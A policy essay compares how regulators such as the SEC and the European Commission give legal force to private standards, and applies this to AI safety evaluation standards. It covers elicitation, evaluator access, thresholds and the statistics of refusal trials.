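# Private Standard Setters for AI Safety Evaluation and the Regulators That Recognize Them

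## What is delegated, and the four arrangements compared

Governments often leave the technical detail of a law to private bodies. The statute sets a general requirement, such as accurate company accounts or safe aviation software, and an organization outside government writes the standards that accountants or engineers follow. Legislators and regulators in the United States and Europe are now deciding how far to use this method for artificial intelligence, where the standards would specify how to test a system for dangerous or unlawful behavior.

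An evaluation standard is a written rule that fixes how to test an AI system, what counts as a result and how the tester reports it. A standard setter is the body that writes and maintains the rule. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes an unusually concrete example, a standard for generative AI services that a state-authorized Chinese committee issued in 2024. The developer must assemble at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second.

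A private body's standard has no legal effect until a regulator officially gives it one, an act called recognition. Recognition can require companies to follow the standard, or it can have the weaker effect of making compliance with the standard count as evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

The standing worry about delegating to private standard setters is capture, in which a rule-making body comes to serve the interests of those it regulates over the public's. Public agencies suffer from it too. Hadfield and Clark list the familiar channels, including lobbying and campaign money, professional networks that regulators share with industry, and dependence on information that only the industry holds. Industry may also supply a private standard setter's committee members and budget, which adds two more channels. So capture counts against delegation only to the extent that a private body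 is easier to capture than the agency that would otherwise do the work.

### Four jobs

AI testing involves four jobs that different organizations can do: writing the evaluation standard, testing systems against it, accrediting the testers, and enforcing the result. Debates about AI testing tend to conflate them. *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter in a report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, describes how US financial reporting keeps them fairly separate. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private nonprofit, writes the accounting rules. Audit firms check companies' accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, registers the audit firms, inspects them and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces securities law and oversees both boards.

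A "FASB for AI" would have a wider job than FASB has. FASB's standards govern what a company reports. The PCAOB sets the rules for how an auditor checks the report, and the SEC must approve the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget. An AI evaluation standard does some of both, since it defines the result and the procedure that produces it. An AI body modeled on FASB would therefore take on some work that Congress chose to place under closer public control.

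Confusing these jobs also leads people to misread the evidence. Credit rating agencies are often cited as a warning because debt issuers paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators (the organizations that test or audit a system against a standard). That seems right, but the analogy concerns paying testers and is less relevant to a body that only writes rules. FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US brokers, writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes them, so a proposal for a "FINRA for AI" would delegate much more than a proposal for a FASB. Nguyen and colleagues propose separate institutions and funding from the start for safety specifications, shared testing infrastructure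 and the evaluations themselves.

### Four arrangements

**FASB and the SEC.** The SEC has legal authority to write accounting standards for listed companies but has mostly chosen not to use it. It has treated FASB's standards as authoritative since 1973. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened the legal basis for this practice. Under the act, the SEC may recognize a private body's accounting principles as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain criteria, including the ability to keep standards current and to improve financial reporting and investor protection. The act also preserves the SEC's power to set standards itself. The SEC reaffirmed FASB's status in 2003. Companies with listed securities fund FASB through a compulsory levy called the accounting support fee.

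**CEN and CENELEC under the EU AI Act.** The AI Act of 2024 borrows its method from European product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. The act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, and the European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards that turn those requirements into technical specifications. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the standards, with experts who apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard then has a presumption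 of conformity, meaning that its system is legally assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disputes this has to prove its case. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the EU has so far relied instead on a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

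**The ISO/IEC committee.** The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. ISO is a nonprofit network of national standards bodies, some independent of government and some, like Canada's, state-owned. Most of the experts who draft its standards work for companies that will adopt them, according to Hadfield and Clark, and ISO sells the texts. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards available in summer 2022, on terms that forbade sharing them. No regulator backs SC 42, so its standards stay voluntary until a government, a customer or a regional body adopts them. CEN can adopt an ISO standard whole, but the Commission asked for a new European standard instead of ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, because it found that the standard's goals and definitions differ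 from those of the quality management system in the AI Act.

**NIST and CAISI.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a public agency in the US Commerce Department. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, helps organizations identify and manage the risks of their AI systems. The framework is voluntary, and NIST did not design it as a test of legal compliance. In 2025, the department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that works with developers on testing and voluntary guidelines. NIST's position is roughly the reverse of that of FASB, a private body whose standards companies must follow.

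| | Writes | Tests | Accredits the testers | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB and the SEC | FASB (accounting), PCAOB (auditing) | Audit firms | PCAOB | SEC |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | CEN and CENELEC | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an outside certifier | Member states | National authorities |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Committees of experts from national bodies | The adopting company, or a certifier it hires | National accreditation bodies | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
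| NIST and CAISI | Agency staff, with public comment | Developers; CAISI by agreement | Nobody | Nobody |

### The argument over delegation

Delegation is supposed to solve what Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit, meaning that AI law and guidance lack the detail that would tell a developer how a system must perform. Other fields have such detail. Canada's flammability rules for soft toys specify the angle of the fabric sample (45 degrees), how soon it may catch fire and how far the flame may travel in seven seconds. For aviation software, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts compliance with DO-178C, a detailed standard from the private association RTCA. By contrast, an AI law can require a system to be "fair", but there are several statistical measures of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

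The usual reason for delegating to a private body is expertise. People who can test the most advanced models increasingly work in the private sector, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and governments struggle to hire them. Delegation can also be faster, since a committee can revise a technical document without waiting for a legislature, and it moves part of the cost off the public budget. A 1995 US statute already requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Some supporters add a political argument. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

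These reasons have merit but are weaker than they first look. The expertise exists, but much of the content of a good standard has yet to be developed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most. A private committee faces these problems as much as an agency does. China's experience counts against the claim that delegation is faster. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a committee under state authority issued the numerical tests in 2024. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody yet knows how those tests affect the quality and cost of the systems. The savings are partial at best, because a government that delegates still has to pay for people who can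 tell whether the private body is doing its job.

Hadfield and Clark call it a "false hope" that standards bodies will fix the technical deficit. Their main example is ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a business to adopt a policy on responsible AI, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts against those objectives, and keep records. The business decides what the objectives mean in technical terms, so it can comply in full without meeting any outside threshold for how its system behaves. They trace this partly to the laws, which require firms to manage risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable. If they are right, changing the standard setter would not help much unless the government also gave the new one a more precise assignment.

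Hadfield and Clark's deeper objection is that governments are handing political trade-offs to private actors who do not answer to the public, a problem they call the democratic deficit. Early standards bodies dealt with screw threads and steel rails, where the public had little at stake beyond a working market. Even boiler safety, for which the private Franklin Institute produced standards in 1836, raised no real conflict of values, since everyone wanted to prevent riverboat explosions. AI standards reach further into political questions. ISO's 2021 technical report on bias, for example, offers statistical metrics for a harm that courts and specialized regulators otherwise judge through legal concepts such as disparate impact. Large companies can also afford to send full-time staff to standards committees, while small firms and public interest groups mostly cannot. But Hadfield and Clark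 do not think opening up the committees would be enough, because they believe private bodies should not make these decisions at all.

Some AI safety testing looks like the boiler case. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help a terrorist make a toxin, and working out how to test a model for that ability is a job for specialists. People disagree about the threshold, which requires deciding how much added risk is tolerable, how many legitimate researchers the model may wrongly turn away, and how sure the tester must be before release. Setting a pass mark in a standard means making these decisions, even if unintentionally. The democratic objection is therefore strongest against private bodies that set thresholds, and much weaker against those that specify methods and leave the pass mark to a public authority.

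That is close to the division Hadfield and Clark propose. In their "regulatory markets", governments would set the outcomes and license competing private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one of them. Clark works at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and the plan would let developers choose and switch regulators, which would again tempt them to shop for a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that danger and say governments must check results and be willing to revoke licenses. They concede that their model cannot create political will where it is missing.

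Other critics want less delegation than that. A September letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asks Congress to empower the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations, but not as a substitute for public oversight. The letter objects to companies writing their own rules, and FASB's defenders would reply that a private standard setter can be independent of the companies it writes for. In practice, that independence depends on who appoints the members, who votes and who pays.

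The choice among these arrangements is still open in 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body for advanced AI modeled on FINRA, and within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. A draft executive order to create such a body has since stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. California acted without the federal government. Its law of September 9 provides for the state to designate independent verification organizations, which are private evaluators with proven competence to assess AI systems (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In Europe the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, took legal effect on October 14 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It covers how a provider manages quality across its organization and does not set rules for testing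 a model.

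## How a private text gains legal force

The SEC recognizes a standard setter, FASB, so listed companies must follow each new FASB accounting standard without any further decision by the SEC. The European Commission recognizes standards one at a time. A standard that CEN and CENELEC issue for the AI Act has no effect under the act until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. The SEC's method is quicker, but the Commission's lets the regulator reject a bad text before any company can rely on it.

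### FASB: recognizing the body

The SEC gets its power over company accounts from the federal securities statutes of 1933 and 1934. Even before FASB existed, the SEC left the detailed work of setting accounting standards to private bodies that the accounting profession had designated. In 1973 it announced in Accounting Series Release No. 150 that it would rely on FASB, and for almost thirty years the arrangement rested on that statement of policy.

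Congress added conditions in 2002. Under section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC may recognize accounting principles as "generally accepted" if the body that sets them:

- is a private entity;
- has a board of trustees that serves the public interest, with a majority who have no ties to a registered accounting firm and have had none for two years before joining;
- draws its funding from the levy in section 109 of the act;
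- has procedures for promptly considering changes, by majority vote of its members, as new accounting issues and business practices emerge;
- considers the need to keep standards current, and how far international convergence would serve the public interest and protect investors.

The SEC must also determine that the body is capable of improving financial reporting and the protection of investors.

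Nearly all of these requirements concern organization and procedure. Only the requirement of capability bears on whether the standards are any good, and it calls for a single judgment about the body rather than one about each standard. The independence rule limits the number of trustees from accounting firms but does not mention executives of the companies whose accounts the standards govern. A legislature that copied section 108 for AI would have to decide whether the equivalent rule should keep out evaluators, developers or both.

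The SEC (2003) applied the criteria fairly loosely in a policy statement dated April 25, 2003. It relied on its past relationship with FASB's parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, to conclude that the foundation serves the public interest. The section 109 levy had not yet started, so the SEC recognized FASB in the expectation that the funding would follow. Because the document was a policy statement and not a rule, the SEC did not have to invite public comment on it.

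In return for recognition, the SEC expected the foundation to tell it in advance about appointments to either board and consider its views, though the foundation makes the final choice. FASB should give timely guidance on issues the SEC considers urgent for investors. If FASB declines to take up an issue or cannot resolve it in time, it should promptly notify the SEC and suggest another solution. The SEC said that it does not dictate the outcome of particular projects so long as the conclusions protect investors. It promised to keep monitoring FASB and to revise the statement if the board stopped meeting the criteria. The act does not limit how many private bodies the SEC may recognize, so FASB has no guaranteed monopoly.

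Recognition has such a strong effect because of a separate SEC rule in Regulation S-X. The SEC presumes that accounts are misleading if they depart from generally accepted principles, even if the company discloses the departure in a footnote. A US company therefore cannot devise its own method and argue that it is just as good. The main exception, which the SEC made itself, allows foreign companies to file under the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board.

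A regulator that recognizes a standard setter can still review some of its products separately. FASB also maintains a taxonomy, the set of electronic tags that companies attach to reported figures, and NTIA records that the SEC accepted the 2023 edition in a separate step. An AI regulator could do the same, recognizing a standard setter as a body while approving each release of its test questions or testing software.

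### The EU: recognizing the text

The European procedure dates from 1985, when the EU adopted its New Approach to product law. Under the AI Act, it begins when the Commission issues a standardisation request specifying the legal requirements that the standards should cover. The current request lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The Commission sent the first version in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, and revised it in 2025.

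While JTC 21 drafts the text, EU officials attend its meetings as registered "European Counsellors" to spot problems early. National standards bodies circulate the draft for public comment and later vote on the final version. Each harmonised standard that the Commission cites has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the act. The annex matters because *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that a standard covers, so a company that follows a standard on logging gets no such presumption for data quality.

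If the Commission reviews the finished standard favorably, it adopts a formal decision and publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The reference is little more than a number and a title. The standard itself remains a copyrighted document that the standards bodies sell.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, the resulting presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The Commission went further in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, writing that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are automatically deemed compliant. The FAQ's account fits the act better, because authorities can still try to prove a breach. Under Article 82, they can also act against a system that meets every requirement but endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

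Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may meet the requirements by other means and supply its own evidence. But a provider of a biometric system, such as remote facial recognition, may assess its own compliance only if it has applied the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, Article 43 of the act requires it to bring in a notified body, an outside certifier that a member state has designated. Most other providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves whether or not they apply the standards.

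The presumption in US securities law penalizes companies that depart from the private standard, while the one in EU law rewards companies that follow it, so a company would want different things from a captured standard setter in each system. Under the SEC's system, a company that dislikes a strict standard has to get it changed because it cannot avoid the standard. Under the EU's system, a company can ignore a strict standard, though doing so has drawbacks, but it benefits from a lenient one because following it puts the burden of proof on the authority. The greater danger in Europe is therefore that industry will help write vague harmonised standards, rather than block them. The Commission's review of standards before it cites them is the main defense against this.

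### From Article 17 to EN 18286

So far, one standard has gone through the whole procedure for the AI Act. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, meaning documented policies and procedures for building the product and looking after it once it is on the market. The article lists thirteen elements, including procedures for examining, testing and validating the system before, during and after development, and how often the provider will carry them out. Another element covers the technical standards the provider applies and, if it does not apply the harmonised ones in full, how it will meet the law instead.

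Existing management standards did not cover everything Article 17 requires. BSI (2026), the British national standards body, compared the article with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and with ISO/IEC 42001. Neither standard covers a strategy for regulatory compliance, reporting serious incidents to authorities, or communicating with regulators and certifiers. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for data management, but it lets a company select which controls to apply, and Article 17 does not.

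JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fill the gap. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* traces the draft to the Commission's request of May 2023 and describes it as an attempt to address all of Article 17. The draft went out for public comment on October 30, 2025, according to *prEN 18286* (2026), a catalogue entry from the authorized seller iTeh Standards. The formal vote closed on June 11, 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a suite and says it applies to every sector. Its legal effect came from Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert dates to October 14. The Commission announced the citation on October 19, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

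A provider can now build its quality system by following each clause of EN 18286 and show an inspector the annex that links those clauses to the law. It also has time to do so, since the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, projects that the law will take full effect only in 2028.

In its 2024 wording, Article 40 gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with "the requirements set out in Section 2" of the relevant chapter, which the European Commission's revised request identifies as Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, so on a literal reading, a standard for it might not create the formal presumption, even though the Commission requested, reviewed and cited the standard for that purpose. The practical difference is probably small, because an authority would struggle to fault a provider for following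 such a standard. But a legislature that wants private standards to have a certain effect should check that its recognition clause includes every duty those standards will cover.

Recognition does not turn EN 18286 into an evaluation standard, because Article 17 lets the provider decide what its tests measure. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a consumer group's view that the standard means stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. It may help, since a company with no test procedures would fail to meet it. The pending standards on accuracy and robustness come closer to evaluation.

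### A private text as part of EU law

If a private document can decide whether a company has obeyed the law, someone has to decide what the document means. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt*, decided in October 2016. James Elliott had built a youth center in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can make the fill swell, and Elliott sued for breach of contract. The case depended partly on EN 13242, a harmonised standard for such material, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret a text written by CEN.

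The court held that it had jurisdiction over the harmonised standard because such a standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. It acknowledged that a private organization had drafted the text, but considered the public control sufficient for jurisdiction because the standard implemented requirements in an EU directive, the Commission had initiated and supervised the work, and the legal effects began only with official publication.

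The judgment left harmonised standards voluntary, so a manufacturer could still prove by other means that its product met the directive. The standard did not bind the Irish courts on how a buyer proves breach of a private contract, and the presumption under the directive did not settle whether the rock was of merchantable quality. Similarly, following a cited standard would help an AI developer against a regulator, but a customer who suffered harm could still sue under national contract law.

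Under the judgment, JTC 21 does not make the final decision on what its AI standards mean. If a provider and an authority disagree about what a clause of EN 18286 requires, a national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The judgment also gives the Commission a reason to review standards closely, since citing a standard now makes it part of EU law.

The next dispute was over public access. Two nonprofit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three concerned toys, and the other described how to simulate wear when testing metal objects for nickel release. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so people have an overriding interest in being able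 to read them. The court also recognized that, although the standards are voluntary, proving compliance without them can involve extra cost and administrative work.

The ruling gave the public a way to get the documents but did not end their sale. iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) still sells EN 18286 as a download. The drafting process is a separate concern. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organizations develop AI standards. Her request is harder to dismiss after the James Elliott judgment, because the committees are drafting texts that can become law.

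### When governments borrow ISO texts

ISO/IEC standards depend on other bodies for legal force. Adoption by CEN turns an ISO/IEC text into a European standard, but providers get no presumption of conformity with the AI Act until the Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers favors ISO texts by requiring governments that regulate goods to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The Commission also says it prefers international standards for AI where they fit the act.

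A legislature can also write an ISO test into a statute. The EU's 2014 tobacco directive caps each cigarette's emissions at 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure them by named ISO methods. This closely parallels an AI law that sets a maximum risk and leaves the test to a standard setter.

Dutch anti-smoking campaigners challenged the EU directive's reference to ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions. Cigarette filters have tiny ventilation holes that a smoker's fingers and lips partly cover but the ISO smoking machine leaves open. The machine therefore draws in more clean air than a smoker does, and the campaigners argued that this made the official emission figures far too low. In February 2022, in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd*, the Court of Justice upheld the reference, although the Official Journal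 had never published the ISO methods. It held that unpublished standards cannot bind the general public but can bind companies that have access to the official version through their national standards body.

The tobacco case weakens one answer to the democratic objection, that elected officials can keep control by setting the threshold and delegating only the method. EU legislators set the threshold, but if the campaigners are right about the machine, the method made it much easier to meet than it appears. An AI standard setter could also make a threshold easier to meet by choosing easy prompts or allowing too few attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A regulator that recognizes a test method needs to know how its results relate to real use, even when the regulator sets the pass mark itself.

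### The American preference for private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 steers federal agencies toward private standards but does not itself make any standard binding. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how agencies should apply the act in Circular A-119. The circular's 2016 revision defines a voluntary consensus body as one with open participation, a balance of interests, due process (published steps such as notice and a chance to object), an appeals process and decisions by consensus. Consensus means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. An agency that writes its own standard when a suitable private one exists must report its reasons to OMB.

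The circular guides agencies in using powers they already have. To make a private standard binding, a regulator normally proposes a rule that refers to it, takes public comments and issues the final rule. Federal Register regulations limit such a reference to the edition the agency names. If the private body revises its text, companies remain bound by the old edition until the agency amends the rule. That would be a serious problem for AI tests, which can go out of date within months.

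Section 108 requires FASB to decide by majority vote, which lets its board overrule a minority, while Circular A-119 favors consensus, which gives objectors more leverage. The SEC's recognition also covers standards that FASB has yet to write. Circular A-119 offers no equivalent standing recognition, so a "FASB for AI" would probably need its own statute. Congress has not given any agency a general power to require safety tests of advanced AI models, so the circular currently has little application in this field.

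NIST's guidance remains voluntary because NIST does not regulate AI developers. Circular A-119's preference for private consensus standards also puts NIST's texts at a slight disadvantage. Another agency that wanted to require a NIST test would have to justify choosing it over a suitable alternative from a private consensus body.

Other lawmakers can still give NIST's work legal effect. Under the Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. The law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change what a defendant has to show by revising it. Much of the profile is suggested actions that companies adapt to their own circumstances, so courts could find it hard to decide whether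 a company "substantially" complied.

### Frontier models and the Code of Practice

EN 18286 and the other standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems, while the most capable general-purpose models fall under a different part of the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, to evaluate them using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. No harmonised standard yet supplies those protocols, although Article 40 would allow one because it also covers general-purpose models. Until such a standard exists, providers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

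Independent experts drafted the code in a process organized by the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter contains the commitments on evaluating models and managing systemic risk. The Commission and the member states' AI Board found the code adequate that August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company can accept the commitments on testing without those on copyright, as xAI did by signing only the safety and security chapter.

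Signing the code has a legal effect, though a weaker one than following a harmonised standard. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate that it meets its obligations until a harmonised standard is available. Under the code's terms, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The burden of proof stays with the provider, and the Commission can examine a signatory's evaluations and find them inadequate. Signing would do little for a company that did not carry out the commitments.

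Signatories gain a more predictable relationship with the regulator. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that it would focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. A provider that stays out must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission suggested that such a provider compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warned that it may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that enforcement of the act began on August 2, 2026. These differences have mattered more since then.

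Lawyers have started to read the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI much as they would read a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The study interprets these terms by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as is standard in EU law, and turns them into a checklist. This attention suggests that the code already shapes what companies think the law requires, even though signing it is voluntary.

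This weaker form of recognition has some advantages for frontier evaluation. Specialists still disagree about how to measure many dangerous abilities, and a presumption of conformity would protect companies that followed a poor test until the authorities could prove the test inadequate. The code leaves the Commission free to ask for better evidence. But the Commission then needs staff who can recognize weak evidence, and developers have less certainty about what will be enough.

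| Text | Who recognizes it | Legal effect | May a company comply another way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB standard | SEC, through standing recognition of FASB | Binding on US listed companies; the SEC presumes that accounts departing from it are misleading | No, unless the SEC provides otherwise, as it does for foreign companies that use international standards |
| Harmonised standard under the AI Act | European Commission, by citing each standard in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers | Yes, with its own evidence; some biometric systems then need an outside certifier |
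| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission and AI Board, by finding the code adequate | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption of conformity | Yes, by showing the Commission other adequate means |
| ISO/IEC standard | Nobody, until a public authority adopts or refers to it | None by itself; otherwise whatever the adopting law provides | Yes, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
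| US private consensus standard | A federal agency, usually by naming one edition in a rule | Binding if the rule requires it; Circular A-119 only creates a preference | Depends on the agency's rule |
| NIST AI guidance | Nobody at the federal level; Texas refers to it in a legal defense | Voluntary; can support a defense in Texas | Yes |

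## What a safety evaluation standard must specify

A regulator that recognizes a private standard gives legal force to whatever the standard contains, so it should first ask whether anyone can write a good enough one. Two competent evaluators who apply the standard to the same model should get about the same result, and that result should predict something about how the model behaves in use. Evaluators can probably get consistent results on many simple tests. Predicting behavior in use is harder, and NIST still lists as an open question how well tests before release predict a model's risks afterwards.

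interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* describes the drafting problem. A rule that is too specific goes out of date before it takes effect, while a rule that is too vague leaves companies unsure what compliance means. The AI Act is deliberately vague, so a private standard setter adds something only if it supplies the details.

### Seven things to fix

Take a test of whether a model would help an untrained person make a toxin. A standard for this test has to fix at least seven things:

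- the capability, meaning what the person could do with the model that they could not do without it;
- the tasks that stand in for the capability, and how to grade them;
- the effort the evaluator spends on drawing out the model's best performance, known as elicitation;
- the evaluator's access to the model and to the developer's records;
- the sample size, meaning how many tasks and how many attempts at each;
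- the threshold at which a result has consequences;
- the report, including who gets to read it.

If a standard specifies the wrong capability, the rest of the test can be pointless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. In the toxin case, a standard could easily test knowledge of textbook chemistry when the real obstacle for an amateur is working out why a procedure failed.

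The choice of tasks carries a similar risk. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automatic grading draws evaluators toward tasks that a machine can score, and recommends checking automatic grades against human judgments on a representative sample. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, produced the paper. Private companies are already helping the US government choose tasks. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) meant to help agencies judge chemistry risks (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). CAISSI, formerly CAISI, is NIST's AI center.

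Honest evaluators are perhaps most likely to disagree about elicitation. A model may fail with one prompt and succeed with a better one, or with more time to reason, or on the fifth attempt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to match the effort that likely misusers could manage. The aim is sensible, but two laboratories could interpret the requirement very differently.

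A standard could be more exact by setting a budget for the evaluator's effort, stated as a number of specialists, weeks and amount of computing power. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does something similar for security when it defines one class of attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The numbers in such a budget would be somewhat arbitrary, but a reader would know how hard the evaluator had tried.

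Access determines what the evaluator can conclude. If the developer leaves the safeguards on, a refusal does not show whether the model could answer without them, which matters if someone bypasses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers usually give deeper access under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A standard that fixed the terms of access would reduce that influence.

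The EU's code largely lets the companies that sign it define their own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The Chinese standard for generative AI services sets a 95 percent refusal rate for everyone. A fixed rate is easier to enforce, but somebody has to justify the number.

Current reporting practice is poor, although reporting may seem the easiest of the seven to standardize. Company blogs, leaderboards and model documentation use incompatible formats and often omit the test conditions. The US government has not set a good example. In August, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a framework for testing advanced models but had not disclosed the document or its metrics. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*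 reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

Evaluators can reasonably keep test questions private, because questions lose their value once they leak and those about toxins may be hazardous in themselves. But evaluators can still publish the method, the sample size and the threshold, which outsiders need to tell a demanding test from an easy one.

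### What 300 clean trials prove

The mathematics of sample size is well understood, yet it is easy to read too much into a clean result. Suppose an evaluator tries 300 times to get a model to help with a forbidden task, and the model refuses every time. If the model fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The evaluator then looks for the largest *p* that would still produce such a clean run 5 percent of the time:

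(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01.

If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on no more than about 3/*n* of attempts. For 300 trials, that is about 1 percent.

A 1 percent ceiling on the failure rate can still leave a high risk, because a determined user can try more than once. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot establish that. To show that a user with 100 attempts has less than a 5 percent chance of causing a failure, the evaluator would need to lower the ceiling to about 0.05 percent, which takes roughly 5,800 clean trials.

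Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of failure and that attempts are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. These assumptions often fail in practice. An evaluator may reach 300 trials by giving the model 30 prompts ten times each. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the repeats add no information, so the evaluator has only 30 useful trials and the ceiling rises to almost 10 percent.

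Real attackers break the assumption too. Sending the same refused prompt 100 times may never work, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a much higher chance of success than 63 percent. An attacker who finds a working method can also post it online for others to copy. The 1 percent ceiling applies only to attempts like those in the test, so the rule for choosing prompts matters as much as the number of trials.

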